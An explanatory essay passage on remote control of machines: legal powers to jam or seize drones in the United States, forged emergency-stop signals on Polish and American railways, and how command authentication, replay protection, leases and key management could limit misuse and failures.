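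Officers' logins could also be stolen. If 10,000 officers each held a login, and each login had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, about ten would be stolen every year. If each login could halt any car in the state, a single theft might be enough to block a city. A stolen key to a kerbside override would only help a thief standing next to the car.

Geofencing carries milder forms of these risks. California defines an emergency as a sudden event that demands immediate action, which should rule out using the power to inconvenience a peaceful protest. But an official can extend the order, and the DMV's rules set no maximum duration. The rules also allow orders to be sent by any commonly available means of communication and don't specify how a company should check that the sender is a real official. Publishing each order afterwards, with the reason and the name of the office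 that sent it, would make misuse easier to catch without slowing the emergency response.

The best arrangement would give emergency crews a physical override that works only at the car and only at low speed, and would send remote orders through the company's staff, who can see the car's surroundings and refuse to stop it on a railway crossing. Police would lose some time in a chase, but that seems acceptable because people are unlikely to flee in a driverless taxi that the company can locate. If a legislature still wants police to stop cars remotely without going through the company, it should limit each command to one car, require the officer to record a reason, and let a court or an independent inspector check the records.

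## Drones over public places: who may lawfully jam them

Since July 2026, state and local officers in the United States who have special federal training may jam a drone or take control of it if it poses a credible threat. Jamming a drone remains illegal for almost everyone else in the country, including most police officers.

### Why jamming is normally illegal

The federal radio regulator, the FCC (2020), lists three bans in the Communications Act of 1934. Section 301 prohibits transmitting without a licence or other authorisation. Section 302(b) prohibits making, importing, selling or operating a jammer, so a householder who orders one from abroad can break the law even without using it. Section 333 prohibits wilful or malicious interference with licensed or authorised radio stations.

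These bans also protect emergency calls. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2022), the then FCC chair explained that jammers can disrupt the signals people use to reach the emergency services. A jammer aimed at a drone could block a call for an ambulance from the crowd below.

Section 333 applies to any "person". The FCC's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations*, a ruling of 2 July 2026, concluded that this word covers state and local governments as well as private people, but not the federal government. Section 333 therefore applied to a sheriff who jammed a drone over a county fair just as it did to a homeowner who jammed one over the garden.

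Anyone who deliberately disables or destroys a drone can also face up to 20 years in prison, because federal law treats it as an aircraft. Intercepting a drone's signals may break wiretap law, and hacking into its link may break computer fraud law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

### The federal exemptions

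In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from several of these criminal laws. *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, a section of the U.S. Code, let agents act only to protect places or people that officials had assessed as high-risk and that fell within certain federal missions, such as Secret Service protection, securing federal prisons and protecting mass gatherings at a governor's request. In that assessment, officials had to consider whether the countermeasures might disrupt wireless communications or injure someone. If an action might affect aviation, the agencies had to coordinate with the FAA.

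The Defense Department has its own exemption in a section of the U.S. Code with the same title. Another section, *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, exempts the Energy Department.

The powers of the first two departments were temporary. Congress extended them at least nine times, once by only five weeks, and the last extension ran to 30 September 2025. Local police who wanted to stop a drone had to work through the FBI, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) notes that the federal agencies considered their own resources too small for the threat.

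### What local police received

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, became law on 18 December 2025. It extended the federal powers to 30 September 2031 and let federal agents act more broadly to enforce the law or protect the public. Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026) gives 2028 as the end date, which doesn't match the statute.

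State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies have their own powers until 31 December 2031. Under the U.S. Code, they may intercept a drone's control signals without the owner's consent, warn the operator, disrupt the link, take control of the drone, confiscate it or use reasonable force to destroy it. They may act only when necessary to mitigate a credible threat to people, facilities, large public events, critical infrastructure or prisons.

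Only officers certified through a national school may disrupt, take over or destroy a drone, and they may use only technology from a federal list. Their agency must report each action to the Justice Department and Homeland Security within 48 hours, giving the time, place, threat, method and known effects.

The two departments set out the details in an interim rule that took effect on 1 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two levels of certification. Officers can qualify online to detect drones and warn their operators, but they need hands-on training at the FBI's centre in Alabama to jam or take over a drone. Officers with only the online certificate may not jam or take over drones, even in an emergency.

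An agency must give the FBI 30 days' notice before an operation that may involve jamming or taking over a drone. It must also submit a plan, signed by a senior official and certified by a lawyer, at least a week ahead. Officers must notify air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment, or as soon as is practical.

These steps suit a football match, which is scheduled months ahead, and the Congressional Research Service notes that prisons can get a standing plan for up to a year. A police force would probably struggle to give 30 days' notice of a drone that turns up at a street protest. The delay may be a good thing there, since the rule forbids using the powers solely to disrupt people exercising their right to free speech.

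An agency that knowingly skips the required federal coordination risks a fine of up to $100,000 per violation or suspension of its powers. It can avoid a penalty for a first procedural lapse if it acted in good faith and reports itself.

### The missing radio permission

The Act exempted local police from the laws on aircraft, wiretapping and computer fraud, but not from the Communications Act, which bans jamming. Police could therefore have broken the law by jamming a drone, even with permission from Congress.

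In its July ruling, the FCC reasoned that local police share the federal government's exemption from section 333 if they have federal training, use federally approved equipment, report to federal officials and stay within their authority. The police also needed permission to transmit, which the FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) granted for 180 days from 2 July. Powers that Congress meant to last until 2031 therefore depend on a permission that expires at the end of December 2026 unless the FCC renews it.

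The permission also covers only equipment on a list of approved makes and models. Crowell & Moring note that until the list includes specific products in a category, the interim rule lets agencies use any product in that category. Those agencies would apparently still need their own authorisation from the FCC. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade body, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone decisions.

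### The 2026 World Cup

The World Cup began on 11 June, before the interim rule took effect. All 78 matches in the United States had counter-drone technology (ABC News, *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). On match days, the FAA barred planes and drones from flying below 3,000 feet within 3.5 miles of each stadium, according to Reuters' *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026).

Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026) reported that the FBI had detected nearly 1,600 drones in the restricted zones by 15 July and seized more than 700. These figures don't show how many drones were jammed. Gulf News' *More than 1,000 drones detected since start of World Cup* (2026) counted 1,139 detections, more than 300 "mitigations" and more than 500 seizures at the halfway point. Agents probably took many of the seized drones from their operators on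 the ground, which would explain why there were more seizures than mitigations. Andrew Giuliani, the White House official in charge of the tournament, said the authorities had neutralised drones without force but did not explain how.

The World Cup also wasn't much of a test of the new local powers. New York police worked on an operation that grounded more than 100 drones, but their commissioner, Jessica Tisch, said federal partners "held the legal authority" (Parascandola, 2026, *NYPD authorized to take out rogue drones flying over the U.S. Open*). A tennis tournament in August, the U.S. Open, was to be the first major event where a local force could act alone. By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies.

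A senior New York official said police would use the technology if anyone violated the flight restrictions over the tennis. That sounds broader than the statute, which requires a credible threat. Police could argue that any unidentified drone over a full stadium meets that requirement, because a drone flying at 45 miles an hour covers two miles in under three minutes and they have no time to find out otherwise. But Parascandola's police sources said most of the drones that officers had taken over belonged to hobbyists. If every hobbyist in the wrong place counts as a credible threat, the requirement does little to limit the police.

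### What a jammed drone does

Many consumer drones have a setting for whether they hover, land where they are or fly back to their takeoff point after losing their link. Flying back is often best for the police, because it takes the drone away from the crowd and may lead them to the pilot.

However, a drone needs a position fix to return. If the interference also blocks satellite navigation, the drone will drift with the wind, though it may still hold its height. In a wind of 5 metres a second, it drifts 300 metres in a minute, enough to carry it from an empty car park to a crowded grandstand.

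A jammed drone doesn't usually fall immediately, but it can fall if it hits something, runs out of battery or has a fault. A 900-gram drone that falls 30 metres lands with about 265 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. The FAA allows one category of drone to fly over people only if it would injure them no more severely than a rigid object transferring about 15 joules. Air resistance and the crumpling of the drone's body would reduce the harm, but falling drones are still dangerous. CityNews' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026) reported that the FBI did not plan to shoot any down at the World Cup because of this danger.

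A drone that follows a programmed route may be unaffected by jamming, so jamming is more likely to stop a photographer who has strayed too close than an attacker who planned for it.

### What operators must plan for

The FAA's main rules for small drones (Part 107) don't specify what a drone must do when its link fails. The pilot must check before takeoff that the control link works, and must make sure the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if it goes out of control "for any reason". That phrase seems broad enough to cover jamming by the police. The pilot must also normally keep the drone in sight. ICAO's new lost-link standards are mainly for remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, so they don't specify what a hobbyist's quadcopter must do either.

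To fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, operators have needed a waiver or exemption from the FAA, and they usually have to explain how they will handle a lost link. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing these case-by-case approvals with a standard system of permits and certificates called Part 108. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying below 400 feet. President Trump had called for a final rule by about 1 February 2026, but in late January the FAA was still asking for comments on which aircraft must give way. Operators need individual approval until a final rule takes effect.

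Under the proposal, the drones would largely fly themselves while a person supervised. A short loss of the link should then be less dangerous, because the drone could finish its route or divert to a landing place. Jamming would also be less useful to police, because more of the drones over a city would keep flying without a link.

### Finding the pilot, taking control or jamming

Detection does not interfere with the drone's command link. Sensors pick up the drone's signals, track it and, where possible, locate the operator. An officer can then tell the operator to land it. Industry executives told Reuters that this may be the safest response to a drone that seems only to be collecting information. It is too slow to stop an attack, and a drone that transmits nothing is harder to find.

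Taking over a drone gives the police more control over where it comes down than jamming does. FedScoop's *FBI, DHS emphasize no-drone zones as World Cup kicks off* (2026) describes one supplier's system that takes over a drone and lands it, and another that catches it in a net. A takeover can avoid disrupting other people's radio links, so it is usually better than jamming when it works.

A lawful takeover of a drone is in effect a forged command, so it works only if the drone accepts orders from someone other than its owner. If a manufacturer adds strong authentication, it will keep out the police as well as thieves and terrorists. Governments that want secure delivery drones should therefore expect takeovers to work less often, and should not ask manufacturers to leave drones open to forged commands.

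Jamming needs less knowledge of the particular drone, but it can affect other users, and what the drone does next depends on its settings. *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore* (2026) reports that the Secret Service used jamming to bring down a drone during the football game, which President Trump attended. Jamming makes sense as a late resort, when officers can't take control of the drone and it is more dangerous in the air than it would be if it fell.

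### A broken collarbone and a late delivery of blood

Suppose certified police officers jam a hobbyist's drone 30 metres above a street festival. The drone falls and breaks a woman's collarbone. A medical drone passing 600 metres away also loses its link and lands in a car park, as its operator had programmed it to, so the blood it is carrying reaches the hospital an hour late.

The hobbyist is the easiest person to hold liable. Flying over a dense crowd was careless, and a court could well find that a police response was foreseeable. The hobbyist would argue that the drone was under control until the police jammed it, so a court might divide the blame. The hobbyist may have no insurance, since federal law doesn't require it for small drones.

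The woman could also sue the city for negligence under state law. The FCC's ruling protects the officers from liability under section 333, but it does not settle liability for her broken collarbone, and the SAFER SKIES Act contains no general immunity from injury claims. The city could argue that the Act displaces negligence law because it lets police act "notwithstanding the laws of any particular State". A court seems more likely to read those words as allowing jamming without excusing negligence, but the powers are too new for a settled answer.

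The city may have immunity under state law. Many states shield officials' policy choices but allow claims over careless work. The city might then be immune for deciding to have a jammer at the festival, but not for failing to follow the equipment's operating restrictions. Suing the officers personally under the Constitution would be harder, because an accidental injury to a bystander rarely violates it.

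If FBI agents had done the jamming, the woman would have to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. That law also excludes claims over discretionary policy decisions. Local officers deputised to a federal task force may count as federal agents, so whom she must sue could depend on whether the officer who used the jammer had been deputised.

The medical drone's operator has a different argument, that the police may disrupt only a drone that poses a credible threat and this one posed none. The police would reply that they never meant to affect it. But the Communications Act defines a wilful act as a conscious and deliberate one, whether or not the person meant to break the law, so switching on a jammer that officers knew could reach other drones might qualify. The officers share the federal exemption only while they stay within their authority, and no court has decided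 whether they exceed it when their jamming affects other drones in this way. The notice to air traffic control would have been little help, because a drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than 8 km in the five minutes allowed.

Both claims depend on proving the cause. The best evidence would be the times the jammer went on and off, compared with each drone's log of its link, position, battery and motors. If the hobbyist's drone lost its link two seconds after the jammer came on, the jammer probably cut it. But if the drone then flew steadily for half a minute before a motor failed, the motor failure may have caused the fall. If the medical drone lost its link before the jammer came on, the police are not to blame. The clocks on the jammer and the drones would have to agree to within a second or so.

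The 48-hour report must state the time of the action and its "known" effects, but the police may not know about a drone that landed in a car park 600 metres away. Agencies must keep an audit trail for at least six years, but they must delete intercepted communications within 180 days unless an exception applies, such as a lawsuit. The police would probably also hold the fallen drone as evidence. The woman should therefore write to them soon and ask them to preserve everything.

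Approved jammers should automatically record when they are switched on and off, in a log that officers can't edit. There is also a good case for making the city compensate injured bystanders without proof of fault, and then letting it recover the money from the drone's pilot, since bystanders like the woman at the festival didn't choose to fly the drone or to jam it.

### When the jamming crosses a border

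International law also limits jamming, and the American statutes don't remove that limit. Article 45 of the ITU's constitution requires all radio stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid causing harmful interference to the radio services of other member states. Interference is harmful if it endangers a navigation or safety service, or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another radio service that follows the ITU's rules.

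Jamming that stays inside one country is therefore mostly a matter for that country's law. Article 34 even lets states cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to their security or contrary to their laws or public order. But Detroit faces Windsor, Canada, across a river about a kilometre wide. If Detroit police jammed a drone and seriously disrupted radio services in Windsor, the United States could breach Article 45 even if the officers had followed the interim rule.

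Article 48 of the ITU Constitution lets states keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations. This exemption could cover soldiers who jammed a drone over a base, but not Detroit's police. Even military installations must, so far as possible, follow the rules on preventing harmful interference. The ITU cannot fine a state that ignores these duties. If jamming in Detroit interfered with radio in Canada, Canada would have to raise the matter with the United States, and could seek arbitration if that failed.

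## Forged stop signals on Polish and American railways, and how a command can be verified

In August 2023 people with radio transmitters halted trains in several parts of Poland by sending an emergency stop command that worked without any check on who had sent it. In July 2025 CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, disclosed a similar weakness in a device that can apply the brakes on American trains. Railways in both countries had known about the problem for years. Cryptography can prevent most forgeries, but the railways must first replace thousands of radios, and it can't guarantee that a genuine command will arrive.

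### Poland's emergency stop

Poland's radio-stop system triggers the emergency brakes of trains within range. The railways decided to introduce it after a collision near Otłoczyn in August 1980 that killed 67 people, according to the Polish railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn. A freight train had set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train, and the signallers who realised this had no way to stop either train.

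On the night of 25 August 2023, someone sent the stop command without authority in the north-western region of West Pomerania. Staff in several places also reported hearing the Russian national anthem on their radios. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reported that police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29, on 27 August and accused them of stopping trains three times that morning. The older man was a police officer in Białystok. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reported that his force dismissed him and a court ordered both men held for three months.

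The two suspects can't have been behind all of the incidents, because Stanisław Żaryn, a government security official, said another one followed their arrest (TVN24's *Investigation into series of train stoppages* (2023)). By 1 p.m. on Tuesday 29 August, false commands had stopped 25 trains in four regions. Żaryn alleged that the sabotage was in support of Russia, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023), while a cybersecurity website thought it was probably a prank, and the anthem is consistent with either explanation.

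Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, the state company that runs the tracks, said false stops were fairly common and never affected safety. The stops delayed passenger trains by between less than a minute and about 15 minutes, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*. An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* said the command cannot change signals or send a train down another track.

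Poland's internal security agency (ABW) took a later case more seriously. In April 2025, its officers helped catch a 57-year-old man in Wrocław who had allegedly been stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* (ABW, 2025) describes a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. Merchel is probably right about the typical false stop, but "never" is too strong for a command that a stranger can send whenever he chooses.

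### Why Poland has not finished the repair

Poland's audit office had warned about misuse some five years before the August incidents. Orszulak's *Raport Najwyższej Izby Kontroli w sprawie bezpieczeństwa na kolei* reports nearly 2,000 improper uses of a railway warning system in five years. Her summary doesn't name the system, but the description fits radio-stop, and the average of about 400 a year is consistent with the "several hundred" given by Industrial Cyber's expert. Z Biegiem Szyn quotes the auditors' finding that misuse grew every year while PKP PLK did little more than record it and look for the culprits, usually without success.

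After the August incidents, Merchel promised to replace analogue radios faster. The replacement would cost about 200 million złoty in total, much of it for the train companies. He later said the work would take another year, and the train companies still had 42% of their devices to replace, according to Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio-stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*.

In January 2025, PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with ones that could handle a harder-to-forge stop command, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The company planned to start analysing such a command that year, but could introduce it only after successful tests and with the train companies' agreement.

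The ministry said the railways could switch off the analogue system completely only once GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways, was running. According to TVN24's *W przyszłym roku pociągi przyspieszą do 250 km/h* (2025), GSM-R covered less than 10% of the rail network and was forecast to be complete in 2030. Gaps may remain even then, because PKP PLK's settlement with the builders dropped some of the lines in the original plan, according to Murator Plus' *Wielki kontrakt na kolei* (2026), an article written with the help of AI.

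PKP PLK, the train companies and the ministry that supervises the project share responsibility for the delay. The train companies also have little incentive to buy new radios first, because those radios must keep responding to the old command for as long as some dispatchers can send only that one. A company that pays early therefore gets little protection until all the others have paid.

### America's end-of-train devices

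American freight trains used to end with a caboose, a wagon for crew who watched the rear. Railways replaced it with an end-of-train device, which reports by radio to a unit in the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), first published on 10 July 2025, warns that an attacker could send brake commands to the device. This could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail, a danger the Polish command doesn't seem to pose. The weakness affects every version of the protocol, and CISA knew of no attack that had used it.

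Most of the history comes from Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits. In SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* (2025), he says he found the problem in 2012 and later learned that somebody had reported it to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005. The AAR wanted proof from outside the laboratory, which would have been hard to provide safely. In 2016 it disputed a magazine article based on his findings. Eric Reuter, the other researcher, presented the weakness at a conference in 2018, and Smith submitted it again in 2024.

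The AAR had not given SecurityWeek its account. But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, confirmed that the rail sector had understood the problem for more than a decade, so the main accusation of delay is well founded.

Smith said an attacker could shut down the whole national railway system. Butera replied that an attacker would need access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, and that a widespread attack would need a large presence across the country. Butera is more convincing about a national shutdown, because a transmitter affects only trains within its range. But one derailed train carrying chemicals would be bad enough that the difficulty of a national attack doesn't justify leaving trains exposed for 20 years.

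An AAR committee maintains the protocol, and the AAR also represents the railways that would pay to replace it. The manufacturers can't fix the protocol alone. Siemens told customers that the flaw was in the protocol and that no software fix was planned. SecurityWeek reported that about 25,000 locomotive units and 45,000 end-of-train devices needed upgrading, starting in 2026. In the September 2025 revision of its advisory, CISA still described the AAR as "pursuing" new equipment.

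A partial upgrade will help less than one might expect from the number of new devices, because both ends of a train need the new protocol. If railways replaced half of the front devices and half of the rear devices, then paired them at random, only a quarter of trains would have new equipment at both ends.

### A secret key and a tag

MAVLink 2, a message protocol that many small drones use, includes an optional way to authenticate commands. Suppose a pilot orders a drone to turn left. The pilot's computer and the drone both store the same secret key, a 256-bit number. The computer runs the key, the order and a time stamp through a hash function, a public formula that turns any input into a number of fixed length. Changing "left" to "right" would produce a different number, and nobody can calculate the correct one without the key.

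The computer attaches the first 48 bits of the result to the order as a tag. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and ignores the order if its result differs from the tag.

A 48-bit tag has 2⁴⁸ possible values, so a random guess succeeds once in about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ tries. At a thousand guesses a second, a forger would need about 8,900 years on average. The odds are much better if the owner derives the key from a short password, because the forger can then try likely passwords instead of random tags. If the owner doesn't set the drone to refuse unsigned orders, a forger can leave out the tag.

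Many protocols also attach a checksum, which catches accidental transmission errors but doesn't authenticate the order, since a forger can calculate the right checksum for a false one.

### A clock against old orders

A tag alone doesn't stop someone from recording a genuine order and sending it again, because Monday's "climb" order would still carry a valid tag on Tuesday. MAVLink guards against this with a time stamp that counts in steps of ten microseconds from the start of 2015. The drone rejects any message whose stamp isn't later than that of the last message it accepted on the same connection. When a new connection starts, it also rejects messages stamped more than a minute behind its own clock.

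A counter could do the same job without a clock if the sender increased it by one with every order. Either way, the drone has to keep the last value stored when someone changes its battery, or old orders could become valid again.

A counter does not detect an order that arrives late. If "attack the lorry" takes ten minutes to reach the drone and no newer order arrives first, its number is still the highest the drone has received. Orders with serious consequences should therefore also include an expiry time.

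### Who may order what

A valid tag proves only that the sender had the key. Under MAVLink's scheme, a technician who needs to read the battery level and a pilot who steers the drone may share a key, so the tag doesn't show which of them sent a command. A safer design gives each person a separate key and stores each key's permissions in the machine. The technician may read data, the pilot may steer, and only a commander may release a weapon.

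Separate keys also limit the damage from theft. Suppose 5,000 railway radios share one key, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in a year. The chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 39%, and if that happened, the railway would have to change the key in all 5,000. If each radio had its own key, the railway could cancel just the stolen key.

The machine can require approval from two people with different keys for the most serious orders. If each key has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both that year is one in a million. But if both people keep their keys on the same office computer, one burglary could take both. Two-person approval would suit software updates for a whole fleet, or an order to stop a hundred cars at once, which Baidu's engineers gave in Wuhan, according to one unconfirmed account.

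Requiring two people also makes it more likely that nobody can give the order. If each is available 95% of the time, both are available about 90% of the time. If three people hold keys and any two of them can give the order, at least two are available about 99.3% of the time.

Many people should be able to order an emergency stop, each without needing anyone else's approval. In Poland, every dispatcher and driver could have a key that stops trains, while only the dispatcher responsible for the line could clear trains to leave. Staff could still misuse their keys, but it would be clear whose key was used to send each command.

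### A log that shows tampering

After an accident, the operator may want to change the record of what was ordered. A hash function exposes such changes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, they have to recalculate every later entry.

Someone who controls the whole log can do that in a moment. The operator therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. The hash reveals nothing useful about the orders, but if the operator later rewrites or deletes any order logged before it, the outsider can use it to prove the change.

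Because the pilot's computer and the drone share the same key, either could have produced the tag, so the tag can't prove to a court which of them did. Digital signatures solve this by having the pilot sign with a private key that nobody else has, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A captured drone would then contain nothing that helps an enemy forge orders. The signatures are longer (a common type takes 64 bytes, against 6 for MAVLink's tag), which matters on a slow link, but grave orders are rare enough to justify the extra length.

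### When no answer comes back

Anyone who receives a signed MAVLink order can read it unless the operator also encrypts it. Signing doesn't defeat jamming, because a drone can't check an order it never receives. A satellite company can withhold a signed message as easily as an unsigned one.

An operator who sends a recall order and hears nothing back doesn't know whether the drone missed the order or its reply got lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and proved in the 1970s that no exchange of messages can solve it completely.

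Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture their messengers. One general sends "attack at dawn". She won't attack until she knows the message has arrived, so the other sends a confirmation. He doesn't know whether his confirmation has arrived, so he needs one from her, and so on.

To prove this, suppose some exchange of messages did make both generals certain, and take the shortest one that does. Its last message might get lost. The general who sent it can't tell whether it arrived, so he must be willing to attack either way. The other general must also be willing to attack without it, or the sender might attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would do, which contradicts the assumption.

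Repeating an order still helps in practice. If half of all messages get through and the losses are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten recall orders will arrive. Under continuous jamming the losses are not independent, and all ten orders may be lost for the same reason.

### Permission that expires

The operator can get more limited certainty by agreeing on a time limit in advance. In 1989 Cary Gray and David Cheriton, computer scientists at Stanford, proposed "leases" that let a computer rely on its copy of a shared file for a fixed time. If the server that managed the file lost contact with that computer, the server only had to wait until the lease ran out before changing the file.

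A weapon could hold its permission to attack in the same way. It sends a request for a 30-second lease and starts a timer at the same moment. The operator's computer grants the lease with a signed message that refers to that specific request, and the weapon requests another well before the lease expires. To withdraw permission, the operator stops granting leases.

The weapon started its timer before the operator's last grant left, so its lease must end within 30 seconds of that grant, measured on the weapon's clock. If the two clocks run at rates within 1% of each other, the operator has to wait at most 30.3 seconds (30 × 1.01) to know that the weapon's authority has expired, even if no message has got through. This assumes that the machine works as designed, in which case a jammer can shorten the weapon's authority but can't extend it.

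This is consistent with the two generals proof, because during those 30.3 seconds the operator still doesn't know whether the weapon received the last grant or what it is doing with it. The lease also can't recall a missile the weapon has already fired. A mechanism outside the weapon's AI software should enforce the time limit, as Oktenli proposes for a weapon's other permissions.

### The price of a short lease

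A shorter lease gives the operator tighter control but turns more harmless interruptions into stops. Suppose a link drops out ten times an hour, for ten seconds on average. If the dropout lengths follow an exponential distribution and each dropout begins just after a renewal, there will be 10 × e^(−L/10) needless stops per hour, where L is the lease in seconds.

| Lease | Longest wait for the operator | Needless stops |
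|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 3.7 an hour |
| 30 seconds | 30.3 seconds | 1 every 2 hours |
| 60 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 1 every 40 hours |

These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real. The right lease length depends on the consequences of stopping. A weapon that stops attacking for a minute may lose a target, while a car that stops for a minute in a motorway lane may kill someone. Permission to drive therefore needs a longer lease than permission to attack, and some actions, such as pulling over, should need no lease.

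One network failure can also end every lease at once. On the night of 23 June 2026, Deutsche Bahn halted trains throughout Germany because GSM-R, the digital radio that Poland is also installing, had failed. According to Geekweek's *Paraliż kolejowy w Niemczech. Wstrzymano pociągi w całym kraju*, trains generally continued to the nearest station and waited there, though some stopped on open track. The article says the halt lasted about two and a half hours and cites German media reports that a faulty software update was the likely cause. XYZ's *Nocny paraliż kolei w Niemczech. Duże opóźnienia i odwołane pociągi* (2026) reports that Deutsche Bahn restored the system after about an hour. Both may be right if traffic took longer to recover than the radio did.

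Deutsche Bahn's decision was a sensible way to apply the rule of stopping when the signal is lost, since most trains could reach a platform first. It also suggests that Poland will exchange one weakness for another, because a network that blocks unauthorised transmissions can still stop trains across a whole country when it fails.

### A second link that is already authenticated

A machine makes fewer needless stops if it can restore contact before its lease runs out. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, using a small wheeled robot driving around a square with one-metre sides. They interfered with its Wi-Fi for five seconds in each run and compared three ways of switching to another connection.

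The robot took 6.0 seconds on average to restore contact when it had a single Wi-Fi device and used a fixed threshold to detect interference. It had to leave one network, find the other and authenticate itself again. Detecting interference with machine learning cut the average to 2.5 seconds. When the robot had two Wi-Fi devices, both already authenticated, it only had to redirect its messages, which took 0.141 seconds. Its average deviation from the path was then 0.60 centimetres, compared with 2.84 centimetres for the machine-learning method on a single device.

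A remotely driven car at 100 km/h would travel about 70 metres in 2.5 seconds and 4 metres in 0.141 seconds. This comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers measured recovery from the moment the robot detected the interference. They give the simplest method's detection time as about 0.6 seconds, but their formula gives 30 microseconds, so the length of the whole interruption is uncertain. The 6.0-second recovery was longer than the interference, which suggests that simply waiting might have worked as well.

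The main finding is still plausible, because using a connection that is already open is quicker than setting up a new one. But Barajas and colleagues tested one robot against one simple kind of interference, and they acknowledge that a jammer that followed the robot to the second connection could defeat the switch. Both connections also went through the same router, so both would have failed if it had lost power.

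### Nuclear locks

Designers of nuclear weapons face the hardest version of the authentication problem. They use permissive action links, coded locks built into the weapons that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe because officials worried that allied soldiers, a rogue officer or a thief might gain control of one. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes, so nobody can try every possible code.

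The lock must never allow unauthorised use and must never block authorised use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". A longer code or a second key-holder makes unauthorised use less likely, but gives an authorised order more ways to fail. An enemy could also try to prevent retaliation by killing the people who know the codes.

Governments differ in how they balance preventing unauthorized launches against making sure that missiles can be launched when needed. British submarine crews can launch their missiles without a code from the government, because an attack that destroyed London might otherwise disarm the submarines too. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the air force had quietly set the codes meant to prevent unauthorized launches of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that the lock would never delay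 a launch. The air force has denied it.

Drones and trains can avoid some of this dilemma because they obey several kinds of order, and each kind can have its own check. For the release of a weapon, "never" should take priority, so a missing or doubtful signature should block the order. "Always" matters more for an emergency stop. A Polish train that ignored a genuine stop command because of an expired key could cause another collision like the one at Otłoczyn, while a false stop usually delays a train by only a few minutes.

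There is still a case for restricting who can send stop commands. Suppose dispatchers need the stop command 100 times a year and the authentication wrongly rejects one genuine command in 10,000. It would then block a genuine command about once a century, while preventing most of several hundred false stops a year. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how reliable the new radios are, and a railway should measure that before it switches off the old command. Frequent false alarms also reduce safety if they lead drivers and dispatchers to assume that a stop command is fake.

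A nuclear lock also can't be used to recall a weapon once someone has entered the code. It controls only whether the weapon can be armed, whereas a lease has to keep being renewed. Drones that hunt for targets need both kinds of control.

### Who should hold the keys

The people with authority to give an order should hold the keys for it, in a device that signs messages without revealing the key. The network company doesn't need a key. If Ukrainian pilots signed their orders themselves, SpaceX could still withhold the link, but it couldn't forge a command.

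Manufacturers usually keep the key that approves software updates, which is in effect a master key because an update can remove every other check. The machine should therefore install an update only if both the manufacturer and the operator have signed it. This may delay an urgent security repair by a day or two, and an operator who refuses every update will end up with a vulnerable machine, but neither company could secretly change the machine alone.

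If the police had a master key that could take over any drone, a single theft could put every drone at risk, just as one stolen login could put every car at risk if that login could halt any of them. If a state insists on this power, it should use a separate key for each drone, limit the keys to orders such as "land", and require a second agency to approve each use.

Operators also have to plan for lost and stolen keys. A sealed spare key that two officers must open together prevents the loss of one key from making a machine uncontrollable. Cancelling a stolen key is harder, because a machine that is out of contact can't receive the cancellation. A key that expires after a day limits the damage, but a machine out of contact for longer may then reject genuine orders too.

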